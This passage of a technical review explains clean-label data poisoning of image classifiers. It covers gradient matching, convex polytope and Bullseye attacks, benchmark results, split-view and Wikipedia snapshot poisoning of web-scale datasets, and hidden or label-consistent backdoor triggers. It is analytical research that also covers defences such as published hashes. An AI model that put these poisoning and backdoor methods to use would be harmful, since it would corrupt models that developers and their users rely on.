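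Another approach avoids the training steps and, like the early attacks on simple classifiers, calculates how the end point of training shifts when the data change slightly. The gradient of the training loss should be zero at that point, so the parameters have to shift to keep it zero. The calculation involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, and its size was the obstacle for neural networks. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) approximates this matrix using two much smaller matrices for each layer. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, this replaces 100 million entries with 20,000.

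In untargeted poisoning with a budget of 3%, putting the approximation into an existing attack on a small CIFAR-10 network increased the loss of accuracy from 2.04 to 3.44 percentage points and cut the computing time from 21.5 to 6.2 hours. The network reached only 64.3% accuracy on clean data, so the result is better evidence that the approximation makes gradients faster to compute than that it makes poisoning a greater threat.

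### Matching the target's gradient

Gradient matching imitates the effect of adding a mislabelled copy of the target to the training data, which the clean-label restriction forbids. The gradient from that copy would push the network towards the wrong label, and Geiping and colleagues realised that correctly labelled images could do the same. If the poisoned images' combined gradient equalled the mislabelled target's gradient throughout training, the network would learn the wrong label without training on the target.

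An exact match is impossible, because the lengths of gradients vary enormously over a training run. The researchers therefore match only the direction. They take one surrogate, trained on clean data, keep its parameters fixed, and minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle a, p \rangle}{\|a\| \, \|p\|}, \qquad a = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta), y^{\text{adv}}\big), \qquad p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta), y_i\big)$$

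The vector $a$ is the attacker's gradient, computed on the target with the attacker's label. The vector $p$ is the sum of the gradients computed on the $P$ poisons with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between $a$ and $p$. It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The attacker first adds random perturbations to the base images. In each round, they compute the poisons' gradient, change the pixels to bring it closer to the attacker's gradient, and clip the changes to the bound. They run 250 rounds from each of eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. The calculation involves the parameters of every layer, unlike the one used in feature collision. It needs only the poisons, the target and a trained surrogate, so the amount of computation per round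 does not depend on the number of clean images.

An example with two parameters shows why the gradient's direction matters. Let the gradient of the attacker's loss be $(3, 4)$ and the gradient of an unaltered base image be $(4, -3)$. Both have length 5, and their inner product is $12 - 12 = 0$, so the cosine is 0. A small training step on this image leaves the attacker's loss unchanged to a first approximation. Suppose a perturbation changes the image's gradient to $(5, 0)$. Its length is still 5, but the inner product is now 15 and the cosine is $15/25 = 0.6$. When the victim takes an ordinary training step of size $\alpha$ to reduce the loss on this correctly labelled image, the parameters move by $-\alpha(5, 0)$ and the attacker's loss falls by about $15\alpha$.

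This calculation also connects the two methods, because the attacker's loss after one training step falls by roughly $\alpha$ times the inner product of the gradients. Gradient matching is therefore close to a one-step look-ahead, except that it ignores the gradients' lengths. This difference seems important, since Geiping and colleagues' success rate fell from 91.25% to 61.25% when they matched length as well as direction. For very narrow networks, however, matching both worked better. Stopping after 50 rounds instead of 250 also reduced the success rate, to 40%.

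### How large may the victim's steps be?

The first-order estimate holds only for small steps. Over a longer step, the attacker's gradient itself changes, and the step can overshoot. Geiping and colleagues prove a result about when this is harmless. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, $a$ the attacker's gradient and $\gamma$ the angle between them. Let $L$ be a limit on how fast the attacker's gradient can change, per unit of distance in parameter space. A standard inequality then bounds the attacker's loss after a step of size $\alpha$:

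$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha \|a\| \|g\| \cos\gamma + \frac{L}{2} \alpha^2 \|g\|^2$$

The attacker's loss is certain to fall if the middle term outweighs the last one. Dividing both by $\alpha \|g\|^2$ gives the condition

$$\alpha L < 2 \cos\gamma \, \frac{\|a\|}{\|g\|}$$

With the gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ and $L = 1$, any step smaller than 1.2 lowers the attacker's loss. The proof by Geiping and colleagues uses $L$ where the standard inequality has $L/2$, which halves the limit to 0.6. This limit is valid but stricter than necessary.

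Equation 4 in the main text, however, inverts the ratio of lengths, giving $\|g\|/\|a\|$. The two versions agree when both gradients have the same length, so distinguishing them requires gradients of different lengths. Suppose the training gradient is $(50, 0)$ and the attacker's is still $(3, 4)$. The proof limits the step to 0.06, but the printed condition would allow almost 6. With a step of 1 and an attacker's loss that curves upwards at exactly the rate $L = 1$, the first-order term lowers the loss by 150 and the curvature raises it by 1,250, a net increase of 1,100. The printed ratio must therefore be an error, and the proof's version is correct. A long training gradient relative to the attacker's makes overshooting more likely, so it requires smaller steps.

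Geiping and colleagues also conclude that the attacker's gradient eventually shrinks to zero if the cosine stays above a fixed positive number. This also requires that the victim's steps not shrink too quickly, a condition they do not state. Otherwise, training can stop before the attacker's gradient vanishes. Their proof relies on a decrease in the loss that is guaranteed only for steps near the upper limit. Even a vanishing gradient would not guarantee success, since it can occur where the attacker's loss is high.

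The assumption that the alignment lasts is much stronger, as the researchers acknowledge. They optimise the alignment for the parameters of one trained surrogate, but the victim starts from different parameters and passes through thousands of other settings. They also align only the gradient of the poisons, whereas the result concerns the gradient of the entire training set, 99% of which is clean. With a budget of 1% and mini-batches of 128 images, a typical mini-batch contains one or two poisons, and some contain none.

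They offer two reasons to think that some alignment survives. First, without a perturbation bound, the best poison would be the target itself, whose gradient matches at every setting of the parameters, so larger perturbations should carry over better from one setting to another. Second, they trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and another on poisoned data, and recorded the average cosine between the attacker's gradient and the mini-batch gradients in each epoch. Early in training, it was positive for both networks. It stayed positive to the end for the poisoned network but became negative for the clean one, as expected, because learning to classify the target correctly raises the attacker's loss.

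The measurement is good evidence for the mechanism, since the poisons changed the sign of the quantity the theory depends on. It does not verify the assumption in general, because it covers only averages over whole epochs in an example of a successful attack, and because the theory describes plain gradient descent on the full dataset, while the actual training used mini-batches and momentum.

### Ninety per cent on CIFAR-10

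In their main experiments, Geiping and colleagues drew ten cases at random, each with its own target, pair of classes and set of base images. For each case they computed one poisoned dataset and trained eight victims on it, each from new random weights. A success rate on CIFAR-10 therefore covers 80 networks but only ten targets. The budget was usually 1%, and the perturbation bound was 16, twice that of MetaPoison.

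Random cropping and flipping of the training images, which developers use to improve accuracy, made the attack much less successful. Poisons made with a single surrogate succeeded in every trial against victims trained without these transformations, but in only 32.5% of trials against victims trained with them. The researchers then applied random crops and flips to the poisons in every round of the optimisation and computed the gradients through these transformations. This raised the success rate to 91.25% without extra surrogates.

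They compared the method with three alternatives. They tested feature collision and Bullseye, a variant that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, by replacing only the objective in their own procedure. For MetaPoison, they ran the original code. The table shows poison success for a budget of 1%.

| Victim | Gradient matching | MetaPoison | Bullseye | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
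| ResNet-18, bound 16 | 90% | 42.5% | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Six-layer network, bound 32 | 86.25% | 35% (bound 16) | 78.75% | 52.5% |

The ResNet-18 results leave little doubt that matching features fails in a deep network trained from scratch. The six-layer results are more surprising, since feature collision scored 0% when Huang and colleagues tried it. The larger bound and the optimised crops and flips may explain the difference. A surrogate's features can apparently be similar enough to those a shallow victim learns for a collision to carry over to the victim.

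The comparison with MetaPoison is less clear-cut, because better settings for MetaPoison might have narrowed the gap. Its developers had tuned it for a bound of 8 with a colour shift, and it did worse on the six-layer network at a bound of 32 than at 16, so the table gives the figure for 16. Gradient matching does less well under a tighter bound. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with a bound of 8, it succeeded against 45% of ResNet-18 victims when the attacker used one surrogate.

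The poisons hardly affected the rest of the model's behaviour. Validation accuracy stayed at about 92%, and clean and poisoned networks differed by around 0.1 percentage points. The surrogate did not need to be fully trained. At a bound of 16, a surrogate trained for 20 epochs could be enough, while at a bound of 8 the attack improved with further training.

### ImageNet

Gradient matching needs only one trained surrogate and the images it alters, so it can be used on datasets where MetaPoison was impractical. For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues downloaded standard trained models to use as surrogates instead of training their own. Computing a set of poisons took less than four GPU-hours, while they estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 GPU-days, which is at least 3,000 times as much.

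The attack succeeded in 80% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with a poisoning budget of 0.05% and a perturbation bound of 8. It also worked on other common architectures, including a ResNet-34 with a budget of 0.1% and perturbations of less than 8. These were the first targeted poisoning attacks to work on modern networks trained from scratch on the full dataset, and they removed the main reason to think that size alone would protect a model.

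The 80% figure has a wide margin of error. Training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so each of the ten cases had only one victim network, and eight of the ten attacks succeeded. The standard error is about 13 percentage points.

All the poisons also come from one class, so a small budget can cover a large share of it. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so each accounts for about 0.1% of the images. A budget of 0.05% therefore means altering about half the pictures of, say, Labrador retrievers, and 0.1% means altering nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a 1% budget covers only a tenth of one class. An attacker who scatters pictures on the web would find it much harder to supply half of a class than one in 2,000 images from across the dataset, unless the dataset's builders draw that class from only a few sources.

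### Since 2025

Gradient matching is still a standard test in poisoning research. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) uses it to test a method for finding poisons, and *SAGE* (2026), which describes a way to clean poisoned datasets, uses it as the attack on models trained from scratch. The tests in SAGE use 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 and 250 for Tiny ImageNet. They include perturbation bounds of 8, 16 and 22, with 20 different pairs of target and base class for each setting.

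The choice of target now looks more important than the early averages suggested. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* applies gradient matching to 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes and finds that it is effective in general, but that its success varies widely between images. Huang and colleagues had seen the same variation with MetaPoison when they used poisoned images of frogs to attack 20 aeroplane images, one at a time. The success rate depended more on the particular aeroplane than on the pair of classes. An average over ten random targets, like those reported for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, can therefore combine images that almost any set of poisons would cause the network to misclassify with images on which the attack nearly always fails.

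## Do the attacks work on networks and training runs the attacker does not know?

A perturbation exploits the sensitivities of the network on which the attacker computed it. A network with different initial weights or a different arrangement of layers has different sensitivities, and its feature space may not even have the same number of dimensions. In the two-pixel example, the attacker's surrogate computes the feature $x_1 + 10x_2$, so the poison at about $(0.01, 0.10)$ reaches 0.99, next to the target's 1.0. Suppose the victim's network computes $x_1 + 3x_2$ instead, and the features of the other training examples are unchanged. The target's feature is still 1.0, but the poison's is only 0.30. Training on the poison moves the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.90, so the victim still classifies the target correctly.

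Attacks can fail almost completely on a network the attacker does not know. In a transfer-learning test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision succeeded in 49% of trials when the attacker had the victim's frozen network, but in 2% when the victim used a different architecture.

### Surrounding the target

One remedy is to make each poison collide with the target on several surrogates at once, in the hope that it will also collide on the victim's network. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, describe two problems with this. First, a collision requires every feature of the poison to match the target's, which amounts to hundreds or thousands of conditions for each surrogate. With so many conditions to meet, the optimisation tends to make the target visible in the poison. When they used pictures of hooks to attack a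 picture of a fish, almost a whole fish appeared in one of the hook pictures. Second, a poison that collides with the target on every surrogate may still fail to do so on the victim's network.

They therefore relaxed the condition. The attacker places several poisons around the target, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

$$f(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j f(p_j), \qquad q_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j = 1$$

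The target then lies inside the convex polytope that has the poisons as its corners. With three poisons in a plane, this is a triangle. Any linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to the base's class must assign the target to it too. To prove this, let $w \cdot f(x) + c$ be the classifier's score, with a positive score meaning the base's class. Because the weights add up to 1,

$$w \cdot f(t) + c = \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j \big( w \cdot f(p_j) + c \big) > 0,$$

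since a weighted average of positive numbers is positive. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the base class's score and the score of each other class.

If three poisons have features at $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, a target at $(1,1)$ is their weighted average, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A linear classifier's score for the target is then the same weighted average of its scores for the poisons. For example, the score $5 - x - y$ gives the poisons 5, 1 and 1, and gives the target $2.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 3$. No straight line can therefore have all three poisons on one side and the target on the other, even though the nearest poison is 1.4 away from the target. A near-collision does not guarantee this, since the line $y = 0.9$ separates the target from a single poison at $(1, 0.8)$, which is much closer.

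Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse. If the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier gives all the poisons one label and the target another. For a target at $(3,3)$, the same score, $5 - x - y$, is −1, while all three poisons still have positive scores.

The picture in the plane makes the method look better than it is, however. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, and a feature space has hundreds, so the target will practically never lie exactly inside the polytope. The attacker can only bring the two close together. As with a collision, the remaining distance limits how far the target's score can differ from the weighted average of the poisons' scores. The advantage over a collision is that the target can be near any point of the polytope, not just near a particular poison.

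To find the poisons, the attacker minimises the distance between the target and the polytope on $m$ surrogates together:

$$\min_{\{p_j\},\, \{q^{(i)}\}} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\| f^{(i)}(t) - \sum_j q_j^{(i)} f^{(i)}(p_j) \big\|^2}{\big\| f^{(i)}(t) \big\|^2}$$

Dividing by the length of the target's feature vector stops surrogates with large activations from dominating the sum. The weights can differ between surrogates, so the target may lie near one corner on one network and near the opposite side on another. In each round, the attacker finds the best weights for the current images, changes the pixels by one gradient step and clips the total change to the perturbation bound.

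Using more surrogates makes an attack more likely to work on an unknown network, but they all have to fit in memory. Zhu and colleagues got some of the variety of extra surrogates from dropout, which randomly switches off each neuron with a fixed probability and scales up the others to compensate. With dropout on, every round uses a slightly different version of each surrogate. They trained six architectures at three dropout rates, giving 18 surrogates.

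The experiment tested the poisons on eight victim networks. Six shared an architecture with a surrogate but had different weights, and two had architectures not found among the surrogates. Each victim's last layer was retrained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisoned ships, and the attacker wanted the network to classify a particular frog as a ship. Across 50 target frogs, feature collision succeeded at most half the time on every victim, while the polytope attack's success rate was near or above 50% on most of them. The perturbation bound was a generous 25.5.

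When all layers of the victim networks were fine-tuned, a polytope in only the last feature space almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues then built polytopes in several layers, which raised the success rate above 60% on the four architectures that the surrogates covered. GoogLeNet, which differs more from those four, remained very hard to attack.

### Putting the target at the centre

The distance in this objective reaches zero as soon as the target enters the polytope, so the optimisation does not move the target further from the edge. In the triangle above, a target at $(2, 1.9)$ is inside, but only 0.07 from the longest side. If the victim's network adds 0.2 to both coordinates, the target lands outside. A target at the centre, $(1.33, 1.33)$, is at least 0.94 from every side and would stay inside after the same shift.

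Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, therefore fixed all the weights at $1/k$, which makes the average of the poisons' features match the target's. Individual poisons can still lie far from the target, on different sides of it, whereas in a feature collision every poison has to match the target. Zhu and colleagues were therefore not quite right to describe equal weights as the special case that gives feature collision.

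Fixing the weights also removes the slowest step of the computation. In the same transfer-learning test, 4,000 rounds took 1,002 minutes for the convex polytope and 47 for Bullseye. Aghakhani and colleagues used some of the saved time to average the features over three random dropout settings in every round. The computation then took 88 minutes, and the success rate, averaged over the run, was about 7 percentage points higher than the convex polytope's. When the victims fine-tuned all their layers, Bullseye's gain over the convex polytope was 18 points without the dropout averaging and 27 with it. Those computations took 15 and 98 minutes respectively, compared with 1,180 for the convex polytope.

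To check that the central position was responsible, they ran the attack with nine other fixed sets of weights, ranging from very uneven to almost equal. More even weights generally worked better, especially on architectures the attacker did not know.

The attack still failed about half the time. With five poisons and 800 rounds, it succeeded in 42.5% of trials, averaged over the eight victims, and ten poisons raised this to 57.75%. Tightening the bound from 25.5 to about 8 lowered the success rate only to 33%. Frogs and ships were also a slightly easier pair than average. With dropout averaging, the attack succeeded in 47.25% of trials on that pair and 40.83% over all 90 pairs of classes.

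In these experiments, the attacker could train surrogates on the same images as the victim's original network. Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the test with surrogates trained on entirely different CIFAR-10 images. The success rates of both methods fell to 20–25%, and Bullseye lost nearly all its advantage. Even then, the surrogates' images came from the same collection as the victim's, and a real attacker could not always get such images.

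They also tried to make the attack work on new photographs of a physical object. They computed poisons against the average features of five photographs of a car, taken from different angles, and tested the attack on photographs from other angles. It succeeded on 49.56% of these, over 16 percentage points more than when they used a single photograph, without needing more poisons. Only the last layer of each victim network was retrained.

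### What shrank under equal conditions

Comparing such figures across papers is risky because the original tests of feature collision and the convex polytope used different networks and limits on pixel changes, with only 30 and 50 trials per experiment. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore reproduced each attack with 100 trials and random pairs of classes before varying the conditions.

The convex polytope attack succeeded in 88% of trials in its original setting. The success rate was still 80% with a bound of 8, and it rose to 100% when the victim's network had learned its features from a separate dataset. Flipping the target image horizontally reduced the rate to 40%, and using a different architecture for the victim reduced it to 16%. When the networks trained with normalised data, random crops and flips, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard optimiser for image classifiers),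 the rate was 12% in the detailed results, though the main text gives 19%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, the optimiser in the original experiments. Their detailed results support this only for the convex polytope attack, whose success rate fell from 37% with Adam to 12% with SGD when both used normalised and augmented data. Feature collision's success rate went from 42% to 51%, a difference within the margin of error, so its fall from the original 92% must come from the changes to the data.

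The number of training images also mattered, even with the poisoned share fixed at 1%. As the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%. The original papers had mostly used a single pair of classes, but both attacks did slightly worse on those pairs than on random ones, so the choice of classes had not inflated the original results.

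This work led to a benchmark that tests every attack with the same randomly chosen targets and base images, the same number of poisons, the same public networks and a bound of 8. Its transfer-learning part consists of the CIFAR-10 task on which feature collision reached 22% with 25 poisons, and a similar task with 250 poisons on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Known" means that the attacker computed the poisons on the victim's own frozen network, and "unknown" means that the victim used another architecture.

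| Attack | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown | Tiny ImageNet, known | Tiny ImageNet, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 49 | 2 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Bullseye | 85 | 8.5 | 100 | 10.5 |

Bullseye works far better than the other attacks when the attacker has the victim's network, but not when the network is unknown. The convex polytope attack, which Zhu and colleagues designed for unknown networks, does no better on them than feature collision. The attacks in this table used one surrogate, so much of the success in the earlier experiments probably came from using 18.

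Further tests on CIFAR-10 support this. With 250 poisons, ten times the benchmark's number, feature collision succeeded on unknown networks in 17% of trials with one surrogate and in 69% with surrogates of several architectures. The same change raised the convex polytope attack's success rate from 5% to 37%. Feature collision did better than its successor when both used several surrogates and 250 poisons. With 50 or 100 poisons, the two were about equal.

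In the other part of the benchmark, the victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10, and the attacker can poison 1% of the training images, or 500. Geiping and colleagues added gradient matching to the benchmark and computed its poisons on a ResNet-18 unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (Poison Frogs) | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.33% |
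| Convex polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye | 3% | 3% | 1% | 2.33% |
| Gradient matching, one surrogate | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
| Gradient matching, four surrogates | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33.00% |
| Gradient matching, two surrogates of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

With 100 trials in each cell, the averages for feature collision and the convex polytope correspond to four and two successes in 300 attempts, a difference too small to show that either attack works better. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran gradient matching themselves and measured an average of 26%, which is within the margin of error of 29.67%.

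The mixed set of surrogates mainly helped against VGG11, where the success rate rose from 8% to 35%. But the set included every victim's architecture, including VGG11, so that row doesn't test unknown architectures. The row with one surrogate is better evidence, because it shows that poisons made on a ResNet-18 worked well against MobileNetV2 and badly against VGG11. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can cover the likely ones by training a few more networks.

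Although Aghakhani and colleagues designed Bullseye for transfer learning, it succeeded in 44% of trials against networks trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 32% for gradient matching. This shows that matching features can work against networks trained from scratch in some settings, but 25 trials per attack are too few to establish that Bullseye is better. The victim and the attacker's surrogate had the same architecture, VGG16.

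### A commercial training service

A paid training service is a harder test, because its users cannot see which network it trains or how. Huang and colleagues first attacked one, Google's Cloud AutoML, with poisoned CIFAR-10 data. Geiping and colleagues later uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to the same service, using poisons computed on a ResNet-18. In all five runs, the attacker's label was among the model's five most probable classes for the target, and in one run it was the most probable.

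Only the run in which it came first counts as a success. The conditions favoured the attacker: the bound was 32, four times that of the benchmark, and the budget was 0.1%, or roughly one whole class. The test shows that poisons can influence a system whose design the attacker doesn't know, but five runs on the same target give very little idea of how often they would succeed.

### Getting data into the training set

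All these experiments begin with the poisons already in the training data, so they don't test how many images an attacker could place there. Zhao and colleagues list several ways an attacker could add them, including web scraping, open datasets and outside data vendors. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organisations that worried more about poisoning than about other attacks on machine learning.

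An attacker may control only a small share of a dataset of scraped images. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted where the first 100 results came from. The largest source supplied as few as 5 images (for frogs) and at most 14 (for dogs). An attacker who controlled 10% of one class in a dataset with 1,000 classes would control 0.01% of the whole dataset, which is a fifth of the smallest budget at which gradient matching reached 80% on ImageNet.

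Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a way around this limit. Maintainers distribute the largest image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some domains on these lists have expired since the maintainers compiled them, and anyone can buy those domains. The new owner can then serve any image at the old address, and the downloader will pair it with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different images.

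They calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined, according to their text, though their table gives somewhat lower shares. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because its developers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

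To find out whether people still download these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned an error each time, so they did not alter anyone's data.

They tested the effect on a copy of LAION-400M. They found suitable captions whose images they could have replaced for $1,000 in total, inserted 1,000 poisoned images (0.00025% of the dataset), and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make an image filter classify a harmless picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

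These poisons did not have to be clean-label. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks on uncurated data do not need stealth, because nobody compares the images with their captions. An attacker could pair the target image with the wrong caption. Small perturbations become useful when someone checks the images, so the methods in this report are least necessary for the datasets that are easiest to poison.

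Carlini and colleagues describe a second way to poison training data, which applies to datasets built from snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. The snapshot then keeps the change even if a volunteer soon reverts it. The researchers could predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and expect blocked accounts and limits on the editing rate to keep the real figure lower.

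### What the maintainers changed

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from an image file. Changing even one pixel changes the code. The maintainer publishes the hash of every image along with its address, and the downloader discards any file whose hash does not match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), added hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that sent about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded. Three large datasets released after their first warning had no hashes.

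The check would also discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard more than 60% of the images still available. Most of the discarded images had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing or a new file format. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft images to fool it. Clean-label poisons would have an advantage against a perceptual hash because they already look almost the same as the originals.

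Hashes also do not detect poisoning that happened before the maintainer first collected an image. An attacker can therefore still post altered pictures online for a scraper to find, as Shafahi and colleagues proposed, but cannot be sure that anyone will collect them.

Carlini and colleagues proposed visiting Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect about 89.5% of them from a badly timed edit. Another option they proposed was to hold each snapshot back for a day so that moderators' corrections could still be included. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

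### Evidence of real attacks

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could gain access to training data, and the other experiments demonstrated clean-label attacks on data that the researchers controlled. None of these studies placed clean-label poisons in a dataset that an unsuspecting developer then used.

To check whether anyone else had exploited expired domains, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC3M, where they had the original files and could detect any change, the only such domain belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed by August 2022. They checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and none seemed malicious. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

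The search is now several years old, and it was less sensitive for LAION-400M than for CC3M because the researchers did not have the original files. They had to compare a model's numerical summaries of the old and new images, and they counted an image as changed only if the similarity fell below 0.99. A clean-label poison might stay above that limit. A victim would not notice such an attack from the model's test accuracy either.

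## What can perturbed data induce besides one misclassification?

The attacks described so far change the network's answer for one target that the attacker picked before training. Perturbed data can also make the trained model assign any picture containing a certain pattern, called a trigger, to a chosen class. Perturbing a whole dataset can make models trained on it fail on ordinary images, and some data owners do this to protect their data against unauthorised training.

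### Why a network can ignore a trigger

The usual way to plant a trigger relies on wrong labels. The attacker pastes a small pattern onto pictures from various classes and labels them all as one chosen class. Nothing else in the pictures supports this label, so the network learns to associate it with the pattern. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 poisons among 50,000 images were enough to plant the trigger. The poisons were also easy to find. In a training set containing 100 of them, about 20 were among the 300 images with the highest loss under a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images, and their labels were plainly wrong.

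They then added the trigger pattern only to images that already belonged to the attacker's class, and the attack mostly failed. The success rate of a trigger attack is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class once they carry the trigger. Even when they altered 1,250 training images, a quarter of the class, this rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

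To see why, suppose a classifier for two classes computes the score $4.6n + wt$. The natural feature $n$ is 1 for ordinary pictures of the attacker's class and −1 for the other class, and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The logistic function turns the score into the probability of the attacker's class. A training step on a poison raises the trigger's weight $w$ in proportion to one minus this probability. An ordinary picture of the attacker's class already scores 4.6 without the trigger, which gives a probability of 0.99, so the step is proportional to only 0.01 and $w$ hardly grows.

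Now suppose the attacker perturbs the poison so that its natural feature falls to −0.5. Without the trigger, the poison scores −2.3, the network gives its label a probability of 0.09, and the push on $w$ is about 90 times as strong. If the many clean images keep the natural feature's weight at 4.6, $w$ has to reach 6.9 before the network gives the poison's label a probability of 0.99. A test picture from the other class then scores −4.6 without the trigger and 2.3 with it, so adding the trigger changes the predicted class.

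### Weakening the natural features

Turner and colleagues made the poisons hard to classify in two ways. The first used a generative network to move each picture about 20% of the way towards a picture of another class. The second, which worked better, perturbed each picture to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier, as in a test-time adversarial example. They limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 300, equivalent to changing each of the 3,072 pixel values by about 5, although single values could change by much more. All the poisons they inspected still matched their labels, but they report no test with independent annotators.

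With these perturbations and a black-and-white square of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner, 75 poisons gave success rates above 50% for half the classes. The square was easy to see. A fainter version, which shifts the pixel values by 16 instead of replacing them, needed about 300 poisons, or 0.6% of the training set. Random crops and flips made a trigger in one corner nearly useless, but they helped the attack once the trigger was copied into all four corners.

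The attacker can also use a faint trigger during training and a strong one afterwards, if nobody inspects the test images. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength trigger succeeded nearly 100% of the time. In the small model, doubling $t$ to 2 likewise raises the triggered picture's score from 2.3 to 9.2.

Several observations support this account. The network's loss on the poisons was low throughout training, but its loss on the same pictures stayed high when Turner and colleagues removed the trigger. When they poisoned all 5,000 pictures of a class, the network misclassified clean pictures of that class because it relied entirely on the trigger. Adding a little random noise to the poisons helped the attack, but adding a lot made it ineffective. Their explanation for the failure is that the network can fit a picture without recognisable features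 by associating the trigger only weakly with the class. In the small model, a natural feature of 0 would need a $w$ of only 4.6, and the triggered picture from the other class would then score exactly 0. Features of a wrong class force the network to give the trigger more weight.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

These poisons still contain the trigger, so an inspector might notice a repeated pattern. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used feature collision to avoid this. They paste the trigger onto a picture $s$ from another class, giving $\tilde{s}$, and then alter a base image $b$ from the attacker's class so that its features match:

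$$\min_{p} \; \|f(p) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p - b\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The training data contains neither $\tilde{s}$ nor the trigger, but the model learns from the poison $p$ to assign the features of triggered pictures to the attacker's class.

One such poison would work only for a single picture with the trigger in a single position. Saha and colleagues therefore compute many poisons together. In each round, they draw new pictures from the other class and paste the trigger at random positions. They then pair each triggered picture with a poison that is nearby in feature space, and adjust the poison to bring its features closer to the picture's. The poisons end up spread over the region of feature space where triggered pictures lie.

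They tested the attack on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, retraining only the last layer of an AlexNet. They added 100 poisons to a training set of 800 clean images per class, with a bound of 16 and a trigger covering less than 2% of the picture. The network still classified 98.2% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy on triggered pictures was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean network, so the attack succeeded about 56% of the time. With 400 poisons, a third of the class, it succeeded 79% of the time, about as often as an attack that uses visible triggers and wrong labels.

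More classes made the attack harder. When the victim retrained only the last layer of a 1,000-class network, 400 poisons succeeded in 36% of cases and 1,000 poisons in 63%. Retraining more layers also weakened the attack, as with other feature collisions. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 50% to 65% when the victim retrained three layers instead of one.

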